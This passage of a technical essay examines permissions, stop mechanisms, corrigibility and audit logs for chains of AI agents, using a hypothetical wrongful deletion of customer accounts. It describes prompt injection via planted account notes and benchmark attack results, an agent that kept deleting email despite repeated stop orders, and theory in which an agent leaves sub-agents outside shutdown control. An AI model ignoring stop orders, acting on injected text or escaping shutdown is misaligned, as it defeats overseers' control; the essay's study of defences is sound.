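| 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.399 | 60% |

They argue that audits and oversight boards cannot remove the leftover part, because these change how a company assigns responsibility, not what anyone can foresee. Greater transparency can help, but they think it does so only by making the agents less autonomous.

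### Testing the theorem

The theorem does not cover a one-way delegation chain, because the chain has no loop. The duplicate-accounts case is less clear, since the agent sends the manager an approval request and then acts on the reply. If that exchange counts as a loop of two, the theorem would stop applying if the company abolished the approval, a change that would be unlikely to improve accountability. The request, the click and the next instruction are better read as steps in a sequence. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof concerns parties that keep adjusting to one another until their behaviour settles, and a single click does not start such a process.

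They conclude that one-way systems can always satisfy the axioms, however autonomous the agents are, but the duplicate accounts example suggests otherwise. The sub-agent's earlier estimate of the chance of a wrongful deletion was 5%, and the manager's was 0.5%. If the first agent made the same estimate as the manager, the caps on the three parties' responsibility are 5%, 0.5% and 0.5%. Together they can be assigned at most 6% of the responsibility, so at least 94% is left over even without a loop.

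The same conflict arises without any AI. If a lone driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident on a journey and does cause one, the foreseeability bound limits the driver's share of responsibility to 0.0001, while completeness requires it to be 1. These two axioms conflict for almost any unlikely outcome, so they account for most of what the theorem attributes to autonomy and feedback. The underlying mistake is treating the probability of a harm as a share of the responsibility for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a division of responsibility exists below the threshold avoids the conflict only by assuming that the limits on the parties' shares add up to at least 1.

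The lemma also has a problem with likely outcomes. It relies on the step that a party who can predict little about an autonomous agent assigns a low probability to the outcome. But an agent can be impossible to predict in detail and still delete the wrong accounts in nine runs out of ten. Anyone who knows that record can foresee a wrongful deletion with a probability of 0.9. An intermediate formula in the appendix includes the outcome's overall probability, but the final bound omits it. Without a reason for that omission, the proof does not establish the threshold.

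Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran simulations on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five humans and five AI agents. Every system with a loop and autonomy above the threshold had responsibility left over, and no system below the threshold did. This result was certain in advance because they calculated the leftover amount as 1 − |C_min| × (1 − autonomy), which is positive exactly when autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/|C_min|. They acknowledge that the experiments check only the model's internal consistency, and that testing it on real systems would require measuring the autonomy of deployed agents.

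Even if one accepts the theorem, a company could avoid its conclusion by making its agents less autonomous or leaving some responsibility unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest assigning responsibility to groups as well as to individuals, which would suit outcomes that arise when several parties adjust to one another.

Rules of liability without fault avoid this problem more directly, because they don't require the harm to have been foreseeable. Tibebu and Shemtaga present this option as giving up attributability too, but it doesn't have to if the liable party contributed to the harm. A company that deployed the agents contributed to what they deleted, whether or not anyone there could have foreseen it. Courts can also hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm, so a customer can recover the full loss from one defendant before anyone has decided how much each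 defendant owes.

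## Permissions for tool calls and sub-agents

Permissions determine which operations an agent can carry out, while liability determines who pays after the accounts are deleted. In a Cartesian frame, withholding a permission removes a row from the agent's table, so the outcome no longer depends on whether the agent would have chosen that row. The company in the example let both agents delete customer records and let neither send email, but these limits did not protect the 40 accounts or the 40 customers who received emails.

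### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges needed to complete the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

Two of their other principles matter for agents. Under "fail-safe defaults", the system refuses an operation unless a rule permits it. Mistakes in rules that grant access usually block something legitimate and are soon noticed, whereas mistakes in rules that forbid access usually let something through and may go unnoticed. "Complete mediation" requires the system to check every access to every object. It also calls for caution in reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

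Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because an agent chooses its operations as it works. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, consider it infeasible to list every action an agent may take and prefer to limit the resources it can reach. An agent removing duplicate customer accounts, for example, could have access to the customer list but not to orders or payroll. This limits the damage it can do, but it could still delete the wrong customers.

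### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a permission that it properly holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers gave the compiler, a program that translates users' code, a licence to write to files in its own directory, SYSX, so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because of the licence, the operating system let the compiler open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

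Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote the statistics under its own licence and the debugging output under the user's authority, but had no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files. Blocking the whole directory would have stopped users with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

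Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Users would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would not have had a capability for it.

An agent that reads untrusted text has the same problem in a worse form. Hardy's compiler received the file name through a separate input, but an agent's prompt combines the manager's request with the results of tool calls, so the language model has to judge from the text which sentences to obey. Those results may contain a malicious instruction, known as a prompt injection. Suppose a customer writes in their own account notes that another customer's account is a duplicate and should be removed. The customer has no permission to delete anything, but the agent does. If the agent acts on the note, it uses the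 company's authority to serve the customer.

Capabilities only partly solve this problem, because the agent also chooses which records to delete. A capability for the whole customer list would let the agent act on the false note. Separate capabilities for the duplicates would prevent this, but somebody would first have to identify them, which is the task the manager delegated. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes a security system for delegation, reports 14 test cases of this problem, in which the attack and the legitimate task used the same type of action. A rule about types of action could not distinguish them.

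### Passing authority down a chain

Each agent first needs its own identity. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation, in which one party becomes indistinguishable from another, from delegation, in which it keeps its own identity while acting for the other. If the agents impersonated the manager, the database log would attribute all 1,200 deletions to the manager. Saltzer and Schroeder called whatever holds permissions in a computer system the "unit of accountability". An AI agent can be one only in the sense that its name appears in the log, because a person or an organisation still has the duty to explain the outcome.

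Next, the system records the manager's grant, including who gave it, which agent received it, what it covers and when it ends. Without that record, the database can verify which agent is calling but not whether anyone authorized the call.

When the first agent hands over work, it passes on only those of its permissions that the sub-agent needs. Tomašev and colleagues want such limits to specify operations as well as resources, for example by allowing an agent to read certain rows of a database without changing them. An attacker who takes over an agent at the end of the chain then gains only that agent's small share of the permissions.

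Finally, something has to check each operation when the request arrives. If a single tool call runs a script that sends 1,200 deletions to the database, a check in the harness may not reveal which records the script will remove, but the database can check each deletion. Checking on arrival also stops a permission from working within a minute of the manager withdrawing it at noon, although withdrawing it from everything an agent has already started requires additional mechanisms.

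These steps lead to a simple rule. Let U be the set of operations the user may perform, D the set the parent agent passed on, and S the set the sub-agent itself is allowed to perform. The sub-agent's effective permissions E must then satisfy:

E ⊆ U ∩ D ∩ S

An operation must be in all three sets, and conditions such as an expiry time can narrow E further. Each additional agent in the chain adds its own D and S to the intersection. Intersecting with another set never adds an operation, so a longer chain cannot increase anyone's permissions.

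To apply the rule to the duplicate accounts, suppose the sub-agent is a general maintenance agent. Other teams use it to manage backups and send notices, so its own limits allow both. Suppose also that the first agent mistakenly passes on permission to delete backups.

| Operation | In U: the manager may do it | In D: the first agent passed it on | In S: the sub-agent is allowed it | Sub-agent can do it |
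|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete customer records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payment details | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Email customers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Delete backups | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the last three rows fails because of a different set. The bottom row is the least obvious. Without U, a manager who isn't allowed to delete backups could have them deleted by asking an agent that is allowed to delete them.

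The rule still permits the wrongful deletion, because deleting customer records is in all three sets. Restricting the sub-agent to the 1,200 records on the script's list would not have prevented it, since the 40 accounts were on that list. To keep the sub-agent from skipping the test run, the first agent could have passed on only read permission at first and added delete permission once the run had produced its list.

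The company could also have set the database to block the deletion of any customer's last account. That would have saved all 40 accounts even without a test, but someone would have had to foresee this particular mistake.

### Token exchange and its successors

Many online services already use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without receiving the user's password. The application instead presents a token, a piece of data that represents what the user has authorised. OAuth was designed for this case and is not sufficient for a chain of agents.

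Jones and colleagues specify how to exchange one token for another. The request includes a token for the party being represented and can include a second for the party doing the work. The new token can name both, and its "act" field can list a chain of actors. In the duplicate-accounts case, such a token could show that the sub-agent was acting for the first agent, which was acting for the manager.

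The new token may have a narrower scope than the old one, but the specification doesn't require this. The exchange also creates no lasting link between them, so revoking the old token does not necessarily revoke the new one.

Several Internet-Drafts from 2026 try to fill these gaps. Internet-Drafts are working documents that circulate through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that "act" identifies each actor but omits the limits that applied at each hand-over. The server that issues the token also writes the field without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the work. With "act" alone, an investigator could see that the first agent delegated to the sub-agent, but not whether it passed on permission to delete.

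*Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another IETF draft, links each grant cryptographically to the one before it. Whoever receives the final token can check that no grant widened the permissions, extended the expiry or exceeded the maximum length of the chain. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) also requires checking every grant, because a final grant that looks narrow may derive from one that was too wide. Another IETF draft lets an agent create a narrower token for its sub-agent without contacting the server that issued the original, which would suit an agent that starts many short-lived sub-agents.

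There is no common standard yet. According to the IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the group responsible for OAuth expanded its scope in June to include agents that act for users, and several dozen individual drafts now cover parts of the problem.

### Grants for a task, a period or a context

OAuth tokens represent permissions that someone has already decided to grant. OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation engine, has a guide to granting permissions separately for each task. An agent starts with none and receives only what the current task requires, such as permission to create a ticket in one project. The grant can expire after a fixed time or a set number of calls, and the system can check that the calling agent is the one assigned to the task. A sub-agent also starts with no permissions. The first agent can share its whole task with the sub-agent or create a new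 task with fewer permissions. When a task ends, the software deletes that task's grants.

For the duplicate accounts, the second option would allow one task for the test run and another for the deletion. Limiting the number of calls would not have helped, because a single call ran the whole script. OpenFGA also lets a user say "always allow this", which gives an agent a permission that persists across sessions. This saves the user repeated requests but moves away from least privilege.

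Ibrahim and Li's framework adds delegation to the access rules that a company already has. They distinguish six types of delegation:

- full delegation, which has no limits
- scoped delegation, which covers some actions or resources
- conditional delegation, which holds only in a certain context
- depth-bounded delegation, which limits how many times agents can pass the authority on
- temporal delegation, which holds only for a set period
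- group delegation, which needs approval from several parties

Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, an agent gains access to a resource only if a chain of delegation connects it to a person who has that access and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. In their example, a document-reading agent receives a malicious document containing an instruction to push code to a live system. The agent cannot push the code because it holds only a delegation for reading.

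The theorem guarantees less than that example suggests, because it requires a valid chain from the person to the agent but doesn't require every link to have carried the permission in question. If the manager may both read and delete customer records, a sub-agent that received the work only for a test run could also satisfy the theorem's conditions for deleting them. A policy designer has to prevent this with additional conditions or scopes. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that what counts as a narrower grant depends on the field of work.

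The extra checks were usually fast in tests on synthetic data. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, even with about 786,000 recorded relationships. Some checks in the larger models were much slower, and the mean time was up to 2.2 times that of the original rules.

A delegation credential puts the grant in a signed document that the agent carries. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, define a test for whether an agent a may perform an action p for a user u at time t. All four of these conditions must hold:

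- u is the registered owner of a.
- u has granted a permission for p, with a start and an end time.
- t falls between those times.
- u has not revoked the grant.

In their example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 during a set period. They prove that a wallet running on a blockchain carries out an action if and only if it passes the test. The guarantee covers only actions that go through the wallet. Time means the moment when the blockchain finalizes a transaction, so a pending revocation does not yet stop the agent. The definition covers a person's direct grant to an agent. In a chain, the sub-agent would need its own credential from the manager, or there would have to be an additional rule for passing one on.

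Tomašev and colleagues propose matching the type of permission to the stakes. For routine and reversible work, an agent could hold standing permissions. For high-stakes work, it would receive a just-in-time grant, which lasts only as long as the immediate task and may need a human's approval. They also propose "meta-permissions", which govern what permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent may be competent to delete records but a poor judge of which sub-agents can be trusted to do so. Under this scheme, the first agent could have deleted the accounts itself but would have needed an outside check before delegating the deletion. They offer no experimental evidence for these proposals.

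### Tests on AgentDojo

Researchers often test permission systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated services such as banking and travel booking. Some of the data the agent reads contains prompt injections. AgentDojo measures how often these attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes. The second measure is needed because a system could stop every attack by refusing every tool call.

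Progent checks each tool call against a policy, which a person or a language model can write. CaMeL instead changes the agent's structure so that one model plans the work from the user's request and a separate model handles untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan and controls where information can flow, so an instruction hidden in the data should not be able to change the plan.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives Progent's revised results. The other two sources in the table, *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026), each compare both systems with a new one of their own. The figures from *Kairos* are for one of its three agent models.

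| Source | System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | No defence | 39.9% | 79.4% |
| *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | Progent | 1.0% | 76.3% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| *Kairos* | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| *Kairos* | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |

The sources used different models and settings, so only rows from the same source are directly comparable. Both comparisons of Progent and CaMeL found that CaMeL stopped more attacks but completed about half as many tasks. The researchers in both cases had an interest in showing that a new system could do better, but the gap is large and appears in both comparisons. Progent's results may vary partly because of differences in its policies. *Kairos* used a language model for Progent's policies, whereas *Bounded Agents* used policies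 written by hand and saw no successful attacks.

Much simpler limits can also help. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalyses AgentDojo's published runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In one defence, a model reads the user's request and selects the relevant tools before the agent starts. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.7% to 6.5%, with no loss of completed tasks. A classifier that looked for prompt injections cut successful attacks to 7.9%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. Limiting the tools worked better than trying to recognise the attacks, at least for this older model.

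*AutoDojo* (2026) tested five models without defenses and found that newer models resist many of these attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against GPT-4o-mini but only 6.9% against GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks that *AutoDojo* generated succeeded slightly more often against the two newer models, at 8.7% and 1.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still vulnerable, and Progent reduced the generated attacks' success rate against it from 34.7% to 3.6%. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the model completed when it was not under attack, from 63.2% to 57.9%.

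*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without a defence, no attack succeeded against either model. A strict list of permitted operations therefore couldn't reduce successful attacks, and it lowered the share of tasks completed without an attack from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Each condition had only 20 trials, and an attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail in all 20 about 5% of the time. Fable 5 also completed none of the user's tasks when an attack was present, so an injection can disrupt the work even when the model resists it.

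The scoring can also mislead. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked for one hotel, whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for another. The agent booked the correct hotel and quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the answer contained the other hotel's name.

These results are good evidence that permission systems can stop many injections, but not much evidence about honest mistakes. Nobody attacked the agents in the duplicate-accounts case, so a benchmark that counted only successful attacks would give their permission system a perfect score. If it checked only that the duplicates were gone, it would also count the task as completed.

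### Permitted operations and their effects

The company's system would have blocked any email the sub-agent tried to send. But the intersection rule could not prevent the nightly job's emails, because it checks each operation only against the permissions of whoever performs it.

The nightly job resembles Hardy's compiler, since other parties' data determined how it used its own authority. But the user at Tymshare named the billing file in a request to the compiler, whereas neither agent made any request to the job, so the job could not have required the sub-agent to supply a capability to contact those customers. The company would instead have had to record who removed each customer from the list and make the job check whether that party could authorise an email.

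Saltzer and Schroeder use the phrase "putting strings on information" for mechanisms that keep some control over information after a program has received it. They describe one system that labelled every file with the highest level of secrecy among the data used to create it. In 1975, they considered such systems rare and incomplete. CaMeL applies a related idea to the information an agent handles. Extending this idea to the nightly job would mean carrying the labels through the company's database and into every program that reads from it.

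Their tutorial focuses on direct access to information. They called this perhaps the main flaw in their approach, because they saw no conceptual reason to treat direct and indirect access differently, even though the mechanisms differ. The same problem appears when agents divide a task. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an attacker can split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts, so that the harm appears only when the results are combined.

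A company can estimate an agent's indirect reach before granting a permission. It identifies the data the agent may change, finds every process that reads those data, and adds the operations those processes may perform to the agent's reach. It then repeats the search for any data those processes can change. For the sub-agent, the first round would have added the nightly job's permission to email customers.

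This method overstates what an agent is likely to cause, because it includes everything that could follow from a change. In a large company, half the software may read the customer list, so refusing every permission with many possible effects would leave agents with little to do. The list of effects is more useful for finding processes that need their own safeguards. An engineer who found the nightly job on it could add the missing check on mass closures. The 40 emails would then be held for review, and the sub-agent's permissions would stay the same.

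## Stopping an agent and everything it has started

Permissions limit an agent before it starts work, but its overseer may still need to stop it once it is running. The order to stop must also reach everything the agent has started.

### The unheeded stop messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her email inbox. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer that hosted it. According to a message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's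 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it did not stop until she "killed all the processes on the host".

According to Yue, her inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation, as Codex does when a conversation grows too long, and left out her original instruction. That explains the first deletions but not why the agent didn't follow the three orders. The orders may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its turn, or the model may have processed them and continued anyway.

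In either case, her instruction and her stop orders were only text for a model to act on. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, observes that the interface did not treat her constraint as durable. If the agent had been given read-only access to her email, that limit would have survived the condensing. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the model following an instruction. It might not have stopped the deletions if the agent had already handed them to a service on another machine.

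### The duplicate accounts, hour by hour

Suppose the manager approves the deletion script at 4:00 p.m., the first agent instructs the sub-agent at 4:30, and the sub-agent runs the script at 5:00. The nightly job starts at midnight. The table shows the effect of a stop order at different times.

| Time of the order | If it stops only the first agent | If it stops both agents and the script | What the company can still do |
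|---|---|---|---|
| 4:15 p.m. | All the accounts survive | All the accounts survive | Correct the script |
| 4:45 p.m. | The sub-agent still runs the script | All the accounts survive | Correct the script |
| 6:00 p.m. | No effect | No effect | Restore the 40 accounts and prevent the emails |
| 1:00 a.m. | No effect | No effect | Restore the 40 accounts and apologise |

A stop order that arrives while the script is running has to reach the script itself, because stopping the sub-agent's loop doesn't necessarily stop a program it has started. Killing the script halfway could leave some accounts deleted and others untouched. The database can prevent this by treating the whole run as one transaction, which it either completes or cancels.

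Even if the manager received accurate confirmation at 6:00 p.m. that both agents and the script had stopped, the emails would still go out at midnight. To prevent them, someone would have to restore the accounts from a backup or pause the nightly job, and neither is part of stopping an agent. The stop could even make the accounts harder to restore if it revoked the access of the only agent set up to restore records.

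### What a confirmed stop establishes

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested approval pauses, cancellations and timeouts in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. None of the six reliably prevented every effect that a user would expect a stop to prevent, and in some tests an effect took place after the framework had reported the cancellation. The tests used no language model, so the failures came from the frameworks themselves. The frameworks failed in different ways, which suggests that better designs are possible. Khan proposes a separate gate that every outside effect must pass through. This gate blocked all the violations measured in the tests, provided that no effect could bypass it.

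Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop are not enough:

- An acknowledged cancellation shows that a stop request arrived, but work already under way may still finish.
- A process that has exited can no longer act, but its queued messages and scheduled jobs can still run elsewhere.
- A revoked token no longer works, but credentials derived from it may, and a service may complete an operation it has already accepted.

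When an overseer wants to end a grant of authority, such as the manager's, the protocol first records a cut-off, after which nobody can issue new permissions under that grant. Each service that could carry out an effect then installs a "fence", which rejects any later operation that relies on the grant. Finally, the protocol accounts for messages in transit, because one service can truthfully report that it has nothing left to send, and another that it has received nothing, while a message is still travelling between them.

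The protocol certifies a stop only if all this evidence is complete. If a service cannot supply its part, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer never changes it to a success. In Zhu and Wang's tests, an effect scheduled before the stop still went through when they used only a cancellation or only a cut-off, but not when they added the fence. All 17 test cases gave the expected result, though none involved a real outside provider. The tests support the protocol's logic, but companies would still have to persuade their email and database providers to install fences.

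A certificate also does not undo past effects. If the company ran this protocol at 6:00 p.m., it could correctly certify that nothing more would happen under the manager's grant. The nightly job runs under a different grant, so the 40 emails would not make the certificate false.

### Corrigibility and created agents

It can be hard to get a stop order to everything an agent has started, and the agent might also have reasons to create systems that ignore such orders. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. One requirement is that it create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

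A rule that the agent must stop when told does not meet this requirement, because the first agent could obey it at 4:45 p.m. while its sub-agent went on to run the script. Soares and colleagues therefore argue that a measure of successful shutdown must account for what an agent created earlier, as well as whether the agent itself stops.

Even that may not be enough. They examine utility indifference, a technique that aims to leave an agent with no reason either to prevent a shutdown or to cause one. The agent maximises a task score if no stop order comes and a shutdown score if one does. The technique adds an adjustment to the shutdown score:

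adjustment = expected task score without a stop − expected shutdown score after a stop

Suppose that connecting a sub-agent to the stop order lowers the first agent's task score by 1 point, while leaving the sub-agent unconnected would lower the shutdown score by 100 points if an order came.

| First agent's choice | Task score without a stop | Shutdown score | Adjustment | Adjusted score after a stop |
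|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the sub-agent | 49 | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Leave it unconnected | 50 | −100 | 150 | 50 |

Because the adjustment has cancelled the 100-point penalty, the agent expects 50 points if it leaves the sub-agent unconnected and 49 if it connects it, whether or not a stop order comes. It therefore leaves the sub-agent unconnected. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how little the agent would lose by connecting the sub-agent and no matter how bad the failed shutdown would be. In their example, an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery would accept no inconvenience to make the machinery respond to a shutdown command.

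Soares and colleagues doubt that an explicit penalty for creating other agents that cannot be shut down would work, because an agent that still had something to gain would look for actions the penalty did not cover. Later research showed that penalties on an agent's own impact can miss what its subagents do.

It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into making sure its creations obey shutdown commands. An agent told to ensure this no matter what it takes might waste resources checking the same shutdown mechanism over and over. The right way to shut down is also unclear when the agent is halfway through constructing a building, since abandoning the machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

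These results concern agents that maximise an explicit score. A language-model agent has no such score that an engineer could read and adjust. The sub-agent in the example would more likely miss a stop order because nobody had built a way to deliver it. More recent theory does not always cover created agents either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) focuses on how an agent should respond to shutdown requests in particular circumstances, and sets aside the wider requirement to preserve safety measures.

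### What counts as a subagent

A rule about created agents needs a way to recognise them. A second copy of the agent would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a long script would count, or a colleague the agent had persuaded to finish the job. Stuart Armstrong, discussing measures that penalise an agent for its impact on the world, calls identifying subagents in general a "very tricky unsolved problem" and suspects that it has no solution (*Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*).

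Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, replied that some of these measures do not need a definition, because comparing the present with the world before the subagent existed only requires identifying that earlier state. Armstrong also objected that a penalty for creating a subagent is useful only if it is larger than the penalty for not creating one. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters, and said she had only meant to show that creating a subagent does not escape the penalty.

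A more practical way to stop software is to track what Zhu and Wang call "carriers", which include anything that can preserve, pass on or use authority, such as a process, a credential, a queued message or a scheduled job. An engineer can list these without deciding which of them are agents. The list would include the deletion script but not the nightly job, which never used the agents' authority. What a stop should cover depends on the purpose, as does the boundary between an agent and its environment. To prevent all the consequences, an engineer would also have to trace the agents' indirect effects.

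### A guarantee for agents that create others

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) attempts a mathematical guarantee for agents that can create other agents. In each round of the model, an assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. One possible action is creating a sub-agent. A corrigible assistant may create only corrigible sub-agents, and the same condition applies to any agents they create.

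The assistant has five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot compensate for failing to defer. Nayebi proves that the probability of an unapproved action, a lie or an irreversible step within T rounds is at most

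error × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

The error combines mistakes in learning the scores with mistakes in planning. C gets smaller as the safety margins between the weights grow. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the assistant values a reward one round later compared with the same reward now.

The proof assumes that every sub-agent inherits the five scores exactly. It therefore does not show that a corrigible agent would choose to build corrigible sub-agents, the difficulty Soares and colleagues identified. In the duplicate-accounts case, the guarantee would not apply if the sub-agent ran on a different model without those scores.

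The bound also weakens quickly as tasks get longer. For the weights to leave large enough margins, Nayebi requires either that γ be below 1/3 or that the size of rewards be limited. If γ is 0.3, the sum in brackets is already about 73,000 after ten rounds. The required order of the weights seems to lower the limit on γ to about 0.1, which makes the sum larger still. For an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, the error would have to be extremely small for the bound to be informative.

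Corrigibility also does not guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi shows that an assistant that defers perfectly can still do harm if the human approves harmful actions, as the manager did by approving the faulty script.

Checking an unknown sub-agent is harder. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that violates corrigibility only if some other program eventually finishes. A checker that worked in every case could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. It may still be possible to check particular agents, especially simple ones.

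Nayebi also argues that checking is feasible over a limited number of steps. But repeated trials cannot distinguish a zero risk from a very small one. If the sub-agent obeys every stop order in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. A check that ends with the agent's last step would also miss a job scheduled for midnight.

### Revocation, expiry and registries

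Engineers can cut off a sub-agent's authority instead of relying on its goals. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, proposes that revoking an agent's credential also invalidate the credentials of every agent below it in the delegation chain. Tomašev and colleagues suggest automatically revoking credentials this way when monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends this kind of revocation because stopping an agent may otherwise require intervening on each of its sub-agents, and because it does not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation.

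Revoking everything below an agent can cut off too much when several teams share a sub-agent. If the sub-agent that ran the deletion script also manages the company's backups, disabling it could delay the restoration of the 40 accounts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, which keeps a shared agent's access as long as it has another valid source of authority. Zhu and Wang add that the agent must not use this other source to continue the cancelled work without a fresh authorisation. The sub-agent could then keep making backups but could not finish the deletion under the backup team's permission.

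Permissions that expire by default help when nobody notices a problem or a stop order cannot get through. *AgentKernel* limits a sub-agent's credential to the remaining lifetime of its parent's. If the first agent's permission to delete accounts had expired at 4:50 p.m., the sub-agent could not have run the script at 5:00, even if the manager had forgotten about it. But a short expiry also interrupts legitimate long tasks, and it doesn't cancel an operation that a service has already accepted.

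An overseer also needs to know what is running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running unseen after their supervising agent is terminated, and recommends passing any interruption down to them. This requires a registry of every sub-agent, background program and scheduled job that records who started each one and how to stop it. The harness should keep the registry, because an agent's own list could disappear when its conversation is condensed, as Yue's instruction did.

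### Effects that cannot be undone

None of these measures undoes a completed step, so Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for irreversible steps. An overseer has more time to intervene if the agent takes a reversible step first, such as flagging a database entry or drafting an email.

The deletion script could have flagged the 1,200 accounts and left them on the customer list for a week. After a stop order at 6:00 p.m., the company would then still have had time to find the 40 mistakes, and the nightly job would have found no missing customers to email. The delay uses some storage and keeps the duplicates for a few more days. A delay would be less useful if a customer had asked the company to erase their data immediately.

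Whether a step can be undone also depends on what other processes do next. The company could have reversed the deletion completely until midnight, but after that it could restore only the accounts. An engineer who classified database deletions as reversible because a backup existed would have overlooked that deadline. Before allowing the deletion, the company should check when other processes will next read the customer list, and either finish its review by then or make those processes wait.

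## Finding the step that caused a failure

After 40 complaints, the company knows that something went wrong but not which step to repair. To find out, its engineers need a record of what the agents did and a way to identify the step that caused the failure.

### What a record must contain

Suppose the only record is a database log entry showing that the sub-agent ran a script at 5:00 p.m. and deleted 1,200 accounts. A reader would think the deletion originated with the sub-agent, because the entry omits the first agent's instruction, the manager's approval and the query that produced the list. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in *Auditable Agents*. One agent gives a task to a second, which uses an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's call to the service but not the first agent's request.

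To trace the deletion, an investigator needs five pieces of information about it.

| Field | Entry for the deletion | What the investigator cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The sub-agent | Which agent acted |
| Instruction | Do a test run, then run the script | That the sub-agent left something out |
| Authority used | The manager's permission to delete customer records, passed on by the first agent | Whether the deletion was permitted, and by whom |
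| Parent step | The first agent's instruction at 4:30 p.m. | How the deletion connects to the approval and the query |
| Result | The 1,200 deleted accounts | Which accounts to restore |

A delegated credential can supply the third field, but it proves who was allowed to act, not who acted.

The sub-agent's failure to test is harder to record because a skipped step produces no entry. If the log shows no test run, either the sub-agent skipped the test or the software did not record it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of the work, though they regard this as an open problem.

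One missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the company forbids deleting customer records without approval, but its log has no field for approvals. An auditor then can't tell whether the agents followed the rule, however many events the log contains.

The log also needs protection from changes. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a code calculated from the one before, so if someone alters an entry, the codes after it no longer match. Digital signatures let an outsider check the log without trusting the company's system. Signing a log after an incident proves only that nobody has changed it since the signing.

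### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how much of a delegation chain a log preserves. For each relevant step, they list the parties from whoever carried it out back to the principal, then count how many an investigator can identify in order before the first gap. Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of steps for which the whole list is recoverable. Attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average number of parties recovered per step.

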